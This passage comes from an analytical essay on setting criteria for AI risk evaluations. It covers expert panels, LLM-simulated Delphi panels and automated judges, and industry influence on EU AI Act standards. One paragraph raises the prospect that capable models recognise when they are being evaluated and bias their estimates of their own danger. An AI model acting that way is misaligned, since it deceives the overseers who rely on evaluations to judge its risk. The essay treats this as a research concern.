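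Organisers can also create agreement by leaving out borderline cases. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks. The paper cites a review of 210 such benchmarks, which found that developers had disclosed uncertainty about how to label some items in 94% of them. Developers often deal with this by requiring a minimum level of agreement and excluding borderline cases. The remaining items are more reliable, but the benchmark contains fewer of the cases on which people most need guidance.

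One of the five developers needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling before mental health experts agreed sufficiently about which answers were harmful. Another saw disagreement as useful information, because stereotypes that offend people in one country may mean little in another. Either approach can be right, depending on what people disagree about. More training should help when two analysts disagree about whether an attack works over a network, but when experts disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss a patient's wish to die, it may only teach them to apply the organiser's view.

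A perfectly consistent rating can also answer the wrong question. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares CVSS with systems such as EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon. To compare these two, the researchers divided the scores of each into ten bands and calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

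The kappa between CVSS and EPSS was 0.00, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The test is strict, since a flaw in the eighth band of one system and the ninth of the other counts as a disagreement. The two systems are also meant to measure different things, so consistency isn't enough. Even if every analyst gave a flaw the same CVSS score, a company would still not know whether criminals were likely to use it.

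### How quickly criteria date

A consultation usually takes months, and its results stay in use until somebody replaces them. AI can change considerably in that time. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. Suppose a panel had used the trend to set a threshold it expected models to reach in a year, and planned to review it then. After a jump of this size, a model would cross the threshold after five months, and the criterion would be out of date for the remaining seven.

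Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better in practice at *finding* flaws. So a criterion about exploiting flaws could go out of date while one about finding them, written by the same panel on the same day, remained useful. A fixed review date for the whole document doesn't allow for this. Organisers could instead review each criterion when a set condition is met, such as any model passing half the tasks.

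Forecasts can go out of date even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists predicted the length of the longest software tasks that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The measure comes from the evaluator METR, and a task's length is based on how long it takes human experts. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview. More than four-fifths of the progress that the median expert expected by December had happened before the survey closed.

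This shows how little time an organiser may have to act on a forecast. A company that had planned to strengthen its safeguards gradually until December would have needed most of them in May. This does not prove the forecast wrong, since a forecast of a year-end value can be correct even if most of the change comes early.

Of the five benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed between November 2025 and January 2026, only one updated his benchmark regularly. He gave each dataset an estimated expiry date because he expected any prompt he published to end up in AI developers' training data. The other four had made no updates since publication and planned none. They knew that models could learn the answers and that all the leading models might eventually score too highly to compare, but they lacked the time, money or incentive to do anything about it. One had intended to maintain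 his benchmark but lost motivation because he never learned whether anyone was using it.

The developers who worked in industry used internal tests rather than published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. These tests drew on attempts to break the system, records of real use and user complaints. Companies can use these sources to see when a test no longer matches what people do with a product, and then update it. But companies rarely publish the tests, so outsiders can't check whether a revision made one more realistic or just easier to pass.

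A sample of five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts, can't show how common these habits are, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as bias and mental health rather than hacking. Still, the reasons they gave probably apply to security benchmarks too. Academics get credit for publishing something new, and a user who abandons a benchmark has no reason to tell its author. A standing body has a better chance of keeping its work current, as OWASP did by publishing three editions of its list in about three years. Li and colleagues suggest that an institution such as NIST could collect information on which benchmarks people use, and that academics and companies should agree on when to retire one.

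### The case for asking anyway

Somebody has to set the criteria, and for many questions there is no better source than practitioners' judgement, such as how a new kind of attack might work or how much damage a model could do in the hands of someone who has not yet tried. This is less true where past data exist. Trend lines did at least as well as individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, so an organiser should draw one before paying a panel to predict a benchmark score. The experts could then concentrate on whether the trend is likely to break, though the Mythos result showed that this is difficult too.

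A second defence is that structured elicitation is better than unstructured opinion. The strength of the evidence varies by the part of the structure, and it is good for combining answers. In the tournament, the group's median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, enough to move a forecaster from the middle of the field to roughly the 84th percentile. The CVSS survey provides similar evidence on a small scale. For both the Chrome and the Acrobat flaw, the majority chose the answer in the official guidance, although 30% and 40% of individuals, respectively, did not.

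But an organiser could get this benefit by sending out one questionnaire and taking the median answer. The tournament result does not show that later rounds, anonymous feedback or moderated discussion add anything. Dalkey's experiments at RAND tested those features more directly and found modest advantages, but the participants were students answering almanac questions. Supporters of elaborate procedures for setting AI criteria are therefore relying partly on evidence from a very different setting.

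People can change their estimates when given new information. Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of their 77 forecasters again after telling them the results of the laboratory trial and showing them one another's predictions. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The estimates also moved closer together. Because the forecasters received the results and the predictions at the same time, it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the evidence and how much from a wish not to stand out.

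Choosing the right people is harder to justify with data. In the tournament, domain experts were about as accurate as superforecasters, and participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term catastrophic risks. Giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters would therefore do little to settle whether the risk of catastrophe is closer to 1% or 10%, which is the kind of disagreement that matters most for a threshold.

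The case for consulting practitioners is strongest when they judge something close to their work, several of them answer independently, and someone checks the answers soon afterwards. For example, a panel could estimate how long a skilled team would need for a particular exploit, and the organisers could then hire a team to try it. Keeping such answers current would mean asking again every few months, which would be hard to arrange given that few of the experts invited to the ransomware study agreed to take part even once.

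## Language models as substitute panel members

Organisers can ask a language model the same questions every month at little cost, so some researchers now use models to replace or supplement human experts. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the method behind the ransomware study, a human panel needs up to a month of part-time work from each expert to assess one kind of attack. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, during which AI may change enough to make the first answers obsolete. Their simulated version of the ransomware panel took about 11 minutes. It cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

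### A Delphi panel without people

In *Scalable Delphi*, which Lorenz and Fritz published in February 2026 and later revised, a single language model plays every panel member. The organiser writes a briefing on the question and the evidence, then gives each of five copies of the model a persona, which is a short description of an imaginary expert. For questions about cyberattacks, the personas are a defender who watches for intrusions, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

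In the first round, each copy gives an estimate, a range and written reasons without access to the others' answers. Another copy acts as the mediator and summarises the spread of estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without identifying who gave them. The five copies then confirm or revise their estimates, and the organiser takes the mean of the last round's estimates.

Nobody knows the true probability that a criminal using a given AI model will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz looked for signs that the method fails. They checked whether the panels could predict known numbers, whether better evidence improved the predictions, and whether the answers resembled those of human experts.

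To test the panel on known numbers, the researchers hid one published hacking-benchmark score at a time and gave the panel the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.87 to 0.95 in the first version of the study and 0.91 to 0.98 in the revised version, where average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

Some of these predictions are easier than they look. BountyBench scores AI agents separately on finding, exploiting and repairing flaws, and most agents do far better at repairing flaws than at finding them, so guessing the average for each kind of task already gives a correlation of 0.79. For the other two benchmarks, the baseline was the average of the remaining agents' scores. Leaving out a higher score produces a lower average, so this baseline always has a correlation of −1 with the hidden score, and almost any sensible method would do better.

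The tests that gave the models less evidence are more convincing. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names and descriptions of the agents and the benchmark, the predictions for Cybench were close to useless, but the correlation rose above 0.85 when they restored that information. The models were probably not just remembering the scores, because when they were asked for Cybench scores without any other results, their answers were off by 13 to 19 points on average, compared with less than 5 points with the full briefing.

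The ranges were less reliable than the estimates. The true score fell inside them only 39% to 80% of the time, so the ranges were often too narrow. Success on these tests does not show skill at predicting what criminals will do, and the same limit applies to benchmark questions for human experts.

### Simulated and human experts on the same questions

Lorenz and Fritz also reran the malware pilot, in which two groups of human experts had disagreed. GPT-5.1's answers differed from the first group's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The model therefore closely matched only one side of an unresolved dispute. In an earlier check, Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts were closer to the more conservative humans. An organiser could therefore have found a simulated panel to support either side.

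For the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five expert personas. They used a single round because a second had made little difference in early trials. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were often lower than the human panel's, by as much as 70%. Because the risk model multiplies these factors, the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's.

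The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for an AI that could solve a harder task, which makes little sense because the same AI could also solve all the easier ones.

Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the same study shows how much the choice of model matters. The table gives the final median estimates for the most capable AI that the panels considered. The last row is the product of the two medians, so it is only a rough guide.

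| | Without AI | Nine human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year in total | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Replacing GPT-5.1 with Opus 4.1 raises the estimated number of attempts about 19-fold. Opus 4.1 gave much higher counts than the humans. In another study, Sonnet 4.5, from the same company, tended to give lower quantities, but the two studies used different prompts and numbers of rounds. The written reasons don't help an organiser choose between models, because both of Lorenz and Fritz's panels mentioned the same limits on criminals, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but attached very different numbers to them.

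Changing the persona made less difference than changing the underlying model. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, these gaps narrowed to 0.5 and 4.4 points. In the malware pilot, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the results by only 2 to 3 points. A panel of five simulated professions may therefore provide little more than one model's opinion. If the five personas' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their answers reduces the typical error by only 4%.

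### A correct answer that the panel removed

In the ransomware study, most of the simulated panel members misread a question that the human panel understood. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The researchers wanted an estimate of the amount paid by victims who pay, but the wording could also mean the average over all successful attacks, including those in which nobody pays, which is 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. Four of the five personas on each model started from $165,000.

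The remaining Opus persona first answered $575,000 for the least capable AI. After the mediator reported that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, this persona cut its answer to $275,000, saying that its first answer was an outlier. The corresponding GPT persona kept its figure and correctly suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. $165,000 is 70% below $550,000, which matches the largest gap that Murray and colleagues found with their own simulated experts, so the same misreading may explain part of that gap.

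When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, every persona's first answer for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. Being able to rerun a question this way is an advantage over a human panel, whose members can't forget their earlier answers. But the researchers knew to check this question because they had human answers to compare. Murray and colleagues had no human panel for the other eight attack scenarios, although one security expert reviewed all the simulated estimates for implausible values.

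In two of those eight scenarios, the simulated answers implied that the AI of late 2025 *reduced* the expected damage. The written reasons suggested that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also noticed that the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI. That can lower an average even when the best guess rises. For quantities, the researchers calculated the mean as

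(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the best guess without AI is 10, with a range of 0 to 100, which gives a mean of 23.3. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 12 but gives a range of 8 to 16, the mean falls to 12. The risk model would record a drop of nearly half, even though the best guess went up.

### Imaginary analysts in security surveys

Surveys about people's own work are a harder test because the model isn't given a briefing that contains the answer. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared models with staff of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, and ran each one ten times.

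First, they surveyed six professionals about the use of AI in their centres and gave the models personas with the same roles and backgrounds. The humans' answers varied widely. The models' answers had little in common with the humans', and most of the overall similarity scores were zero. Six people are too few to represent the profession. The test was also very demanding because it depended on facts about particular workplaces, such as whether a hospital's security team uses AI, and another analyst with the same job title might have guessed no better.

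The second comparison avoided this problem by asking the models to reproduce the overall results of an earlier study of 20 practitioners. The models matched the general shape of the results but often gave too much weight to rare answers. How successful this looks depends on the measure. Suppose 70%, 28% and 2% of practitioners choose three options, and a model predicts 60%, 30% and 10%. The measure that Giarimpampa and colleagues used for general shape, based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, gives a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. Their stricter measure, based on chi-square divergence, gives 0.75, almost entirely because the model predicted five times the actual share for the rare option. This error matters in a security survey because the rare option could be an attack that only a few people have seen.

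Finally, the researchers compared the models' answers with SANS's annual surveys of practitioners from 2017 to 2025, except 2020. The models' answers hardly followed the changes in practitioners' answers, and they matched poorly whether the survey came before or after the end of the models' training data. Each model gave nearly the same distribution of answers every time, so the errors were consistent rather than random.

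Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that models are useful for trying out a questionnaire but should not replace experts. They tested models much weaker than today's and gave them no example answers, so newer models might do better. Their results probably differ from Lorenz and Fritz's as much because of the task as because of the models. A good briefing contains most of what a panel needs to estimate a benchmark score, but it can't supply the experience of an analyst who hasn't yet answered the survey.

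### Turning interviews into an automated judge

Models can also apply criteria that people have written. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interview senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, showing them real AI answers and asking what makes each one good or bad. A small internal team turns the interviews into written standards. Other experts apply these standards to a set of answers, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. The researchers then adjust an automated judge until its labels match the experts' as closely as possible, without changing the standards to suit the judge.

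So far they have tested the method only on how AI systems report news. The table shows how well two experts agreed on new examples and how well the judge matched the final expert labels. Krippendorff's alpha, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that were right with the share of the experts' labels that the judge found.

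| Decision | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge's match with experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source cited | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The experts' agreement on political lean was just below the researchers' minimum of 0.67. The two columns use different measures, so they can't show whether the judge is as consistent as a person. The judge was much better at classifying individual sources than at rating the sourcing of whole answers. Its scores for whole answers correlated only 0.37 with the experts' scores and differed from them by an average of 12.8 points out of 100. Someone choosing between AI products would probably care more about the whole answers.

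Goldfarb and colleagues argue that expert reasoning is essential because two AI coding agents that wrote their own standards did much worse, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.16 for whole answers. But those agents had no expert labels and only one chance to revise their work, while the researchers had repeatedly tuned their judge against such labels. The researchers also scored the agents on finding bad sources without giving them the experts' definition of one. The comparison shows that expert input helps a judge match experts, but it doesn't show whether the interviews add anything beyond labelled examples. The researchers plan further experiments to separate these contributions.

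The authors have a clear commercial interest in the method. All five list the start-up Forum AI as an affiliation, and the paper has no statement of competing interests. Goldfarb founded the company with Campbell Brown, another former Meta executive, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI*. It started with $3 million in funding (Axios, *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI*, 2025). The investment database Preqin lists the AI company Perplexity among its investors and automated judges among its products, and HumanX's speaker profile *Campbell Brown* describes AI labs as customers. Goldfarb and colleagues reasonably argue that AI companies can't credibly grade their own products, but an evaluator that AI companies pay and partly own also has a conflict of interest.

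Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* calls the selection of experts arguably the most consequential design choice. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that another equally qualified panel might have produced different labels. An automated judge would then apply one panel's preferences to millions of answers, and its consistency could make those preferences look like facts.

### Speed, borrowed opinions and models judging models

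Consistency helps organisers find out what drives an estimate, because they can remove one piece of evidence, run the panel again and see what changes. Similarly, when Lorenz and Fritz updated a study of rising sea levels with measurements made after it, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. They do not claim that this was the right amount. Before the update, the models' medians for 2050 under strong warming were only about half the human experts', so estimates that are quick to revise can still be doubtful to begin with.

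Simulated experts depend on what people have published. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* cites research in which models favoured situations that their training data covered well. Some human experts have investigated attacks that nobody has written about. Organisers could include that knowledge in the briefing, but sending confidential details to an outside AI provider creates a security risk. For a new kind of attack, a simulated panel may add little to the general opinion that practitioners were supposed to correct.

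Using models to help set the criteria for other models is also circular. In the ransomware study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how dangerous current AI was, and its own score on Cybench helped define "current". Murray and colleagues present no evidence that it deliberately played down the danger, and the prompts described a hypothetical AI by the tasks it could solve. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that more capable models may recognise when they are part of an evaluation and bias their answers. Organisers could use models from several developers and check whether each gives lower estimates for its own family, though this would not detect a bias that all the models share.

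Combining models with human experts could keep much of the models' speed. Organisers could first run the questions through several models to find unclear wording, then give the experts the questions on which the models differ most. In the ransomware study, asking experts only about the two counts in the table above would cut each expert's estimates from 50 per round to 10. The experts should also answer a random sample of the remaining questions, since models trained on similar text can agree and still be wrong.

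## How industry priorities enter the criteria, and what limits them

Human experts can supply unpublished knowledge that a language model lacks, but their employers' interests create a risk of capture, in which an industry shapes, at other people's expense, the standard it will be judged by. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), described regulatory capture more broadly, as the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any form. By his definition, a bank's security engineer who corrects a mistake in a government's draft test has taken part in capture. Under the narrower definition, this is ordinary expertise because the correction harmed nobody.

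A criterion that suits a company is weak evidence of capture, because a company can want something that is also good for everyone else. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not establish capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture need not involve corruption. For example, people who have spent their careers preventing data theft may sincerely believe that it is the main risk.

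Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 named advocacy and 10 named influence over academic research. The interviews show what informed observers worry about, but not how often industry influence has changed a rule. Examining how particular criteria came about helps show that.

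### Who can afford to attend

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level, but leaves the details to technical standards. JTC 21, a committee run by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes those standards. Once the European Commission approves a standard and publishes its reference, the law presumes that companies following it comply with the matching part of the Act. The committee's members therefore help decide what "acceptable" means in practice. Before EU lawmakers voted on the Act, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, urged them to ask which private bodies they were empowering.

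CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who appeared to be members.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
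| Everyone else (by subtraction) | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55%. In early 2025, the European Commission told the campaign group that industry still accounted for most participants. But a year later, it cited a questionnaire to the EU Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In that questionnaire, by the committee's own inclusiveness group, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

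Both figures could be right, depending on how consultants are counted. If the 24 consultants count as independents, the share from outside industry in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample rises from 45% to 62%. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent, so outsiders can't tell which classification is better.

Neither figure comes from a full membership list. The campaign group could find only people whose membership was mentioned online, while the Commission put total membership at more than 200. The questionnaire's results are on a platform the public can't access, and the member list there shows only which national standards body appointed each person, not who employs them.

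Headcounts also don't measure how much each person can do. National standards bodies charge membership fees, and experts typically pay for their own travel. A multinational can join the national body in every European country where it has an office. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people involved in the process, several of them anonymously. One, from a nonprofit, waited nine months for access to documents. An officer on a national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and that at most five write the standards. If this is typical, who employs those five matters more than the 55% figure.

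The EU used a different process for its code of practice on general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The Commission appointed 13 experts to draft the code, and about 1,000 participants could give feedback. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model developers had better access than everyone else. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports the groups' findings that developers attended dedicated workshops with the experts drafting the code, while others could do little in workshops beyond upvoting questions with emojis. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels.

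That reply is hard to reconcile with workshops for developers only. But separate workshops can be legitimate, since only the developers know how their internal tests work. Late access is harder to justify because others have little time to respond to any changes. In June 2025, weeks before the code was due, Nemitz and Oueslati argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access.

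The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders had input into the final text. That number does not show how much influence they had. Showing capture would require evidence that particular provisions were weakened at companies' request, and that the companies' reasons did not justify the change. Kroet's article does not identify any such provision.

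### Who writes the first draft

Working groups often begin without a draft and put out an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies with an internal policy can then use it to set the framework for the standard. The closer the standard is to that policy, the less the companies have to change.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, shows how a first draft can bring industry priorities into the criteria. Large US technology companies wanted JTC 21, the European committee, to use the standard for the AI Act's rules on quality management, according to one expert active on both the European and international committees. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the quality management item.

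The Commission explained that "risk" in the international standard means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants but few of them sue, the risk to the company is small, even though the applicants miss out on jobs. A company using the standard's meaning could weigh the applicants' losses against its profits and conclude that it needn't fix the tool.

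This attempt to set the frame failed. The European committee went through the text line by line, and the Commission judged the international standard unsuitable for this part of the Act. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has since approved a different standard, EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The same expert recalled that nobody had challenged the definition of risk at the international level. People noticed the problem only when they had to use the text for a different purpose, which suggests that organisers should ask someone with a different purpose to read the first draft.

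A first draft also affects which harms people consider. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that current priorities in AI safety follow corporate-led initiatives and technical research, and so overlook addiction and deskilling (the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI). Companies have little reason to propose a test of how hard it is to stop using their products.

Hazards may also be missing from a list for reasons other than industry influence. Overreliance on AI ranked low by severity in the Delphi study of 24 AI risks, even though the panel came mainly from universities and research organisations. The severity scale left out weaker social ties, which may explain the low ranking. Addiction and deskilling also develop over months, so they are difficult to test with a fixed set of prompts. A missing hazard is therefore a reason to ask who wrote the list, but it is weak evidence of industry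 capture.

### Who can block a proposal

National delegations vote on the European standards. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in the process, but these organisations cannot vote. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. This gives the company's staff a prominent role in the discussions that produce those delegations' positions, but it does not give Microsoft three votes, because a delegation leader must present the position that the national committee agreed on.

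National committees have a similar makeup to the European one. Industry holds more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch committees, and only two of the British committee's 89 members come from civil society. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries appeared to agree because they raised similar points, but they all turned out to have the same line manager. An organiser should probably treat such points as a single objection.

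Critics of industry can also block proposals, as the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 showed. But when a group fails to agree on a criterion, companies can usually carry on as before, while people who wanted protection go without it. Some interviewees suspected companies of deliberately delaying the European work to keep standard-setting at the international level. They may be right, but honest disagreement over a difficult text would cause the same delay.

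Once approved by the committee, a draft goes out for public comment and a formal vote, and the Commission then decides whether to give it legal effect. Member states and the European Parliament can still object after that. These checks make it harder for companies to get a weak standard into law, but they cannot add a requirement that never made it into the draft.

The Ombudsman examined the Commission's role in this process after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. In her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Her finding is about the Commission's supervision and does not settle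 whether companies have too much influence inside the committee.

### Who sells the resulting test

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models companies that can try to change a benchmark's weights in their own favour. They have reason to try harder when more money depends on the score or when the weights are easier to influence, because extra effort then gains them more. A benchmark that starts as an academic exercise may therefore need stricter rules about who sets its weights once governments or large buyers rely on it.

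An AI developer that has to pass a test may prefer a lenient one or none, while a firm that sells evaluations gains when the criteria demand more testing, especially of the kind it offers. Neither has much reason to propose a cheap test that any customer could run without help, so a panel that includes both may be less balanced than it looks.

*AI Security Priorities* shows this conflict unusually clearly because it discloses its authors' interests in detail. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that four recommendations match services that the security firm Irregular sells to AI companies and governments, and could expand the market for those services: red-teaming specifications, audit protocols, public-private partnerships and wider security standards. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes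 tools for overseeing AI agents, and the disclosure lists three recommendations that match its products. Together, these make up seven of the paper's 18 priorities.

RAND's remedy was independent peer review by people with no financial interest in organisations the recommendations could affect. The reviewers received the full disclosure before they began. RAND asked them whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour the authors with conflicts, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This is better than ordinary peer review, in which a reviewer may not know what the authors sell.

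However, reviewers see a study only after it is finished. They can notice a leading interview question, but they can't tell which projects other researchers would have put on the first list. The disclosure includes RAND's questions to the reviewers but not their answers, so readers have to trust RAND, whose own staff co-wrote the paper. A check for financial interests can also miss a simpler bias, since people who test systems for a living may overestimate the value of testing.

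None of this shows that the seven recommendations are wrong. Irregular's founders may have gone into the business because they thought AI companies needed audits. Gekker and colleagues could provide better evidence by publishing the workshop ratings separately for industry, government and civil society participants. If government participants rated audit protocols as highly as industry participants did, commercial interest would be a less plausible explanation for the result.

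Sellers of testing services also help shape ideas about who should do the testing. At an October 2024 workshop co-organised by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Rumman Chowdhury, who led the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised how AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Later speakers included representatives of Bugcrowd and HackerOne, which run programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws. HackerOne's representative said such programmes had made AI models safer. Independent testing is probably a good idea, and academics at the workshop supported it too, but several of the people recommending it would gain from it.

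A company that sells AI systems can also write the test that ranks its competitors. *IBIB* (2026), written by employees of Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, ranks eleven systems from other organisations, including competitors. The paper discloses this conflict and leaves out the company's own results. But the test material is private, and the paper concedes that readers cannot check it, so they cannot tell whether the tasks favour the kinds of system that Iterate.ai sells.

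The AI Trust and Security Consortium raises several of these concerns. Trust3 AI (2026), which sells software for monitoring and controlling companies' AI agents, announced it in August as an independent standards initiative led by practitioners. Founding membership is limited to 50 security and technology leaders, such as chief information security officers at banks or hospitals. These founders are to write control frameworks, technical designs and governance models, and to share incidents and vendors' performance under strict confidentiality. They also set its charter and agenda before later members join.

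The consortium offers incident details that open processes often lack. Maggie Amato, a founding member who previously worked at Salesforce and Dell, wants to know what failed at a company of similar size, what detected the failure and what it cost. People are more likely to share such details in a small, confidential group, but confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking the criteria against the incidents behind them.

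The announcement gives two options for who writes the rules, "the people who have to defend these systems, or everyone else", and the second group includes the customers whose data the systems hold. It doesn't explain who pays for the consortium, how members will approve a document or whether Trust3 AI can see what they report about its competitors. The company could benefit from contact with 50 potential customers even if it doesn't influence any drafts. However, most eligible members buy security products rather than sell them, so they have little reason to write requirements that only one supplier can meet.

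### The case for industry influence

Companies that run AI systems see attacks and failures that outsiders don't. The European Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes industry expertise, and that private organisations are the main users of the resulting standards. A committee without industry members might write a test that can't be run on real systems, or one that is irrelevant to a competent attacker.

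Criteria also have to be adopted to prevent harm, so a lenient test can prevent more harm than a strict one. Suppose a strict test would prevent 90% of a harm at any company that adopts it, but only 10% of companies do. A lenient test would prevent 40%, and 80% of companies adopt it. If the harm is spread evenly across companies, the strict test prevents 9% of the total and the lenient test prevents 32%.

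Other groups have interests too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists schools and universities, healthcare, lawyers and media companies among the established groups that AI may threaten economically. A campaign group that investigates lobbying also has an incentive to find it. Tran and colleagues found that civil society organisations and universities, as well as businesses, cite their own work in public comments on US AI policy. Of the 38 organisations that accounted for more than half of these self-citations, thirteen were civil society organisations, ten were businesses and nine were universities.

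Companies also don't all want the same thing from the criteria. A hospital chain that buys AI wants its suppliers tested strictly, but the suppliers may not want that. The 54 company representatives counted by Corporate Europe Observatory include people from medical device, telecoms and cybersecurity firms as well as large AI developers, so treating them as one bloc probably exaggerates how united they are.

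These are good reasons to include industry, but they don't show that it should have the final say. A government or a large buyer can increase adoption by requiring the stricter test. In the example above, that test would have prevented 90% of the harm if a law had made every company use it. People outside the companies with the most at stake also know about incidents. At the Princeton workshop, Lauren McIlvenny, who directs an AI security incident response team at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems (reported by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy). An organiser could consult such teams without asking a developer to judge its own product.

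Companies don't always share what they know. Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US government consultations. For comments of equal length, those from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and those from civil society contained 2.3 times as many. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not passed peer review at the time, compared with 39% for universities. These findings count against the idea that industry captures officials by overwhelming them with technical evidence in public comments, but they also weaken the claim that industry's main contribution is evidence, at least in public. Businesses may have better information about incidents than their citations suggest, since an unpublished incident has no paper to cite. They can also share this information in private meetings, which the study did not cover.

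### Separating bias from expertise

A company's security chief who rates model theft above bad medical advice could be drawing on experience or protecting the company. An organiser can't tell which from the rating alone, so they need other evidence.

An organiser can compare people with the same experience but different stakes to help judge whether a priority reflects knowledge or bias. If incident responders at AI developers, in government and at universities all put model theft first, their shared knowledge is the more likely reason. If only the developers' staff do, the organiser has reason to suspect bias, though developers may also have seen attacks that the others haven't. The organiser could give everyone a confidential summary of those attacks and ask them to rate the priorities again. If the ratings converge, that suggests a difference in knowledge explained the gap.

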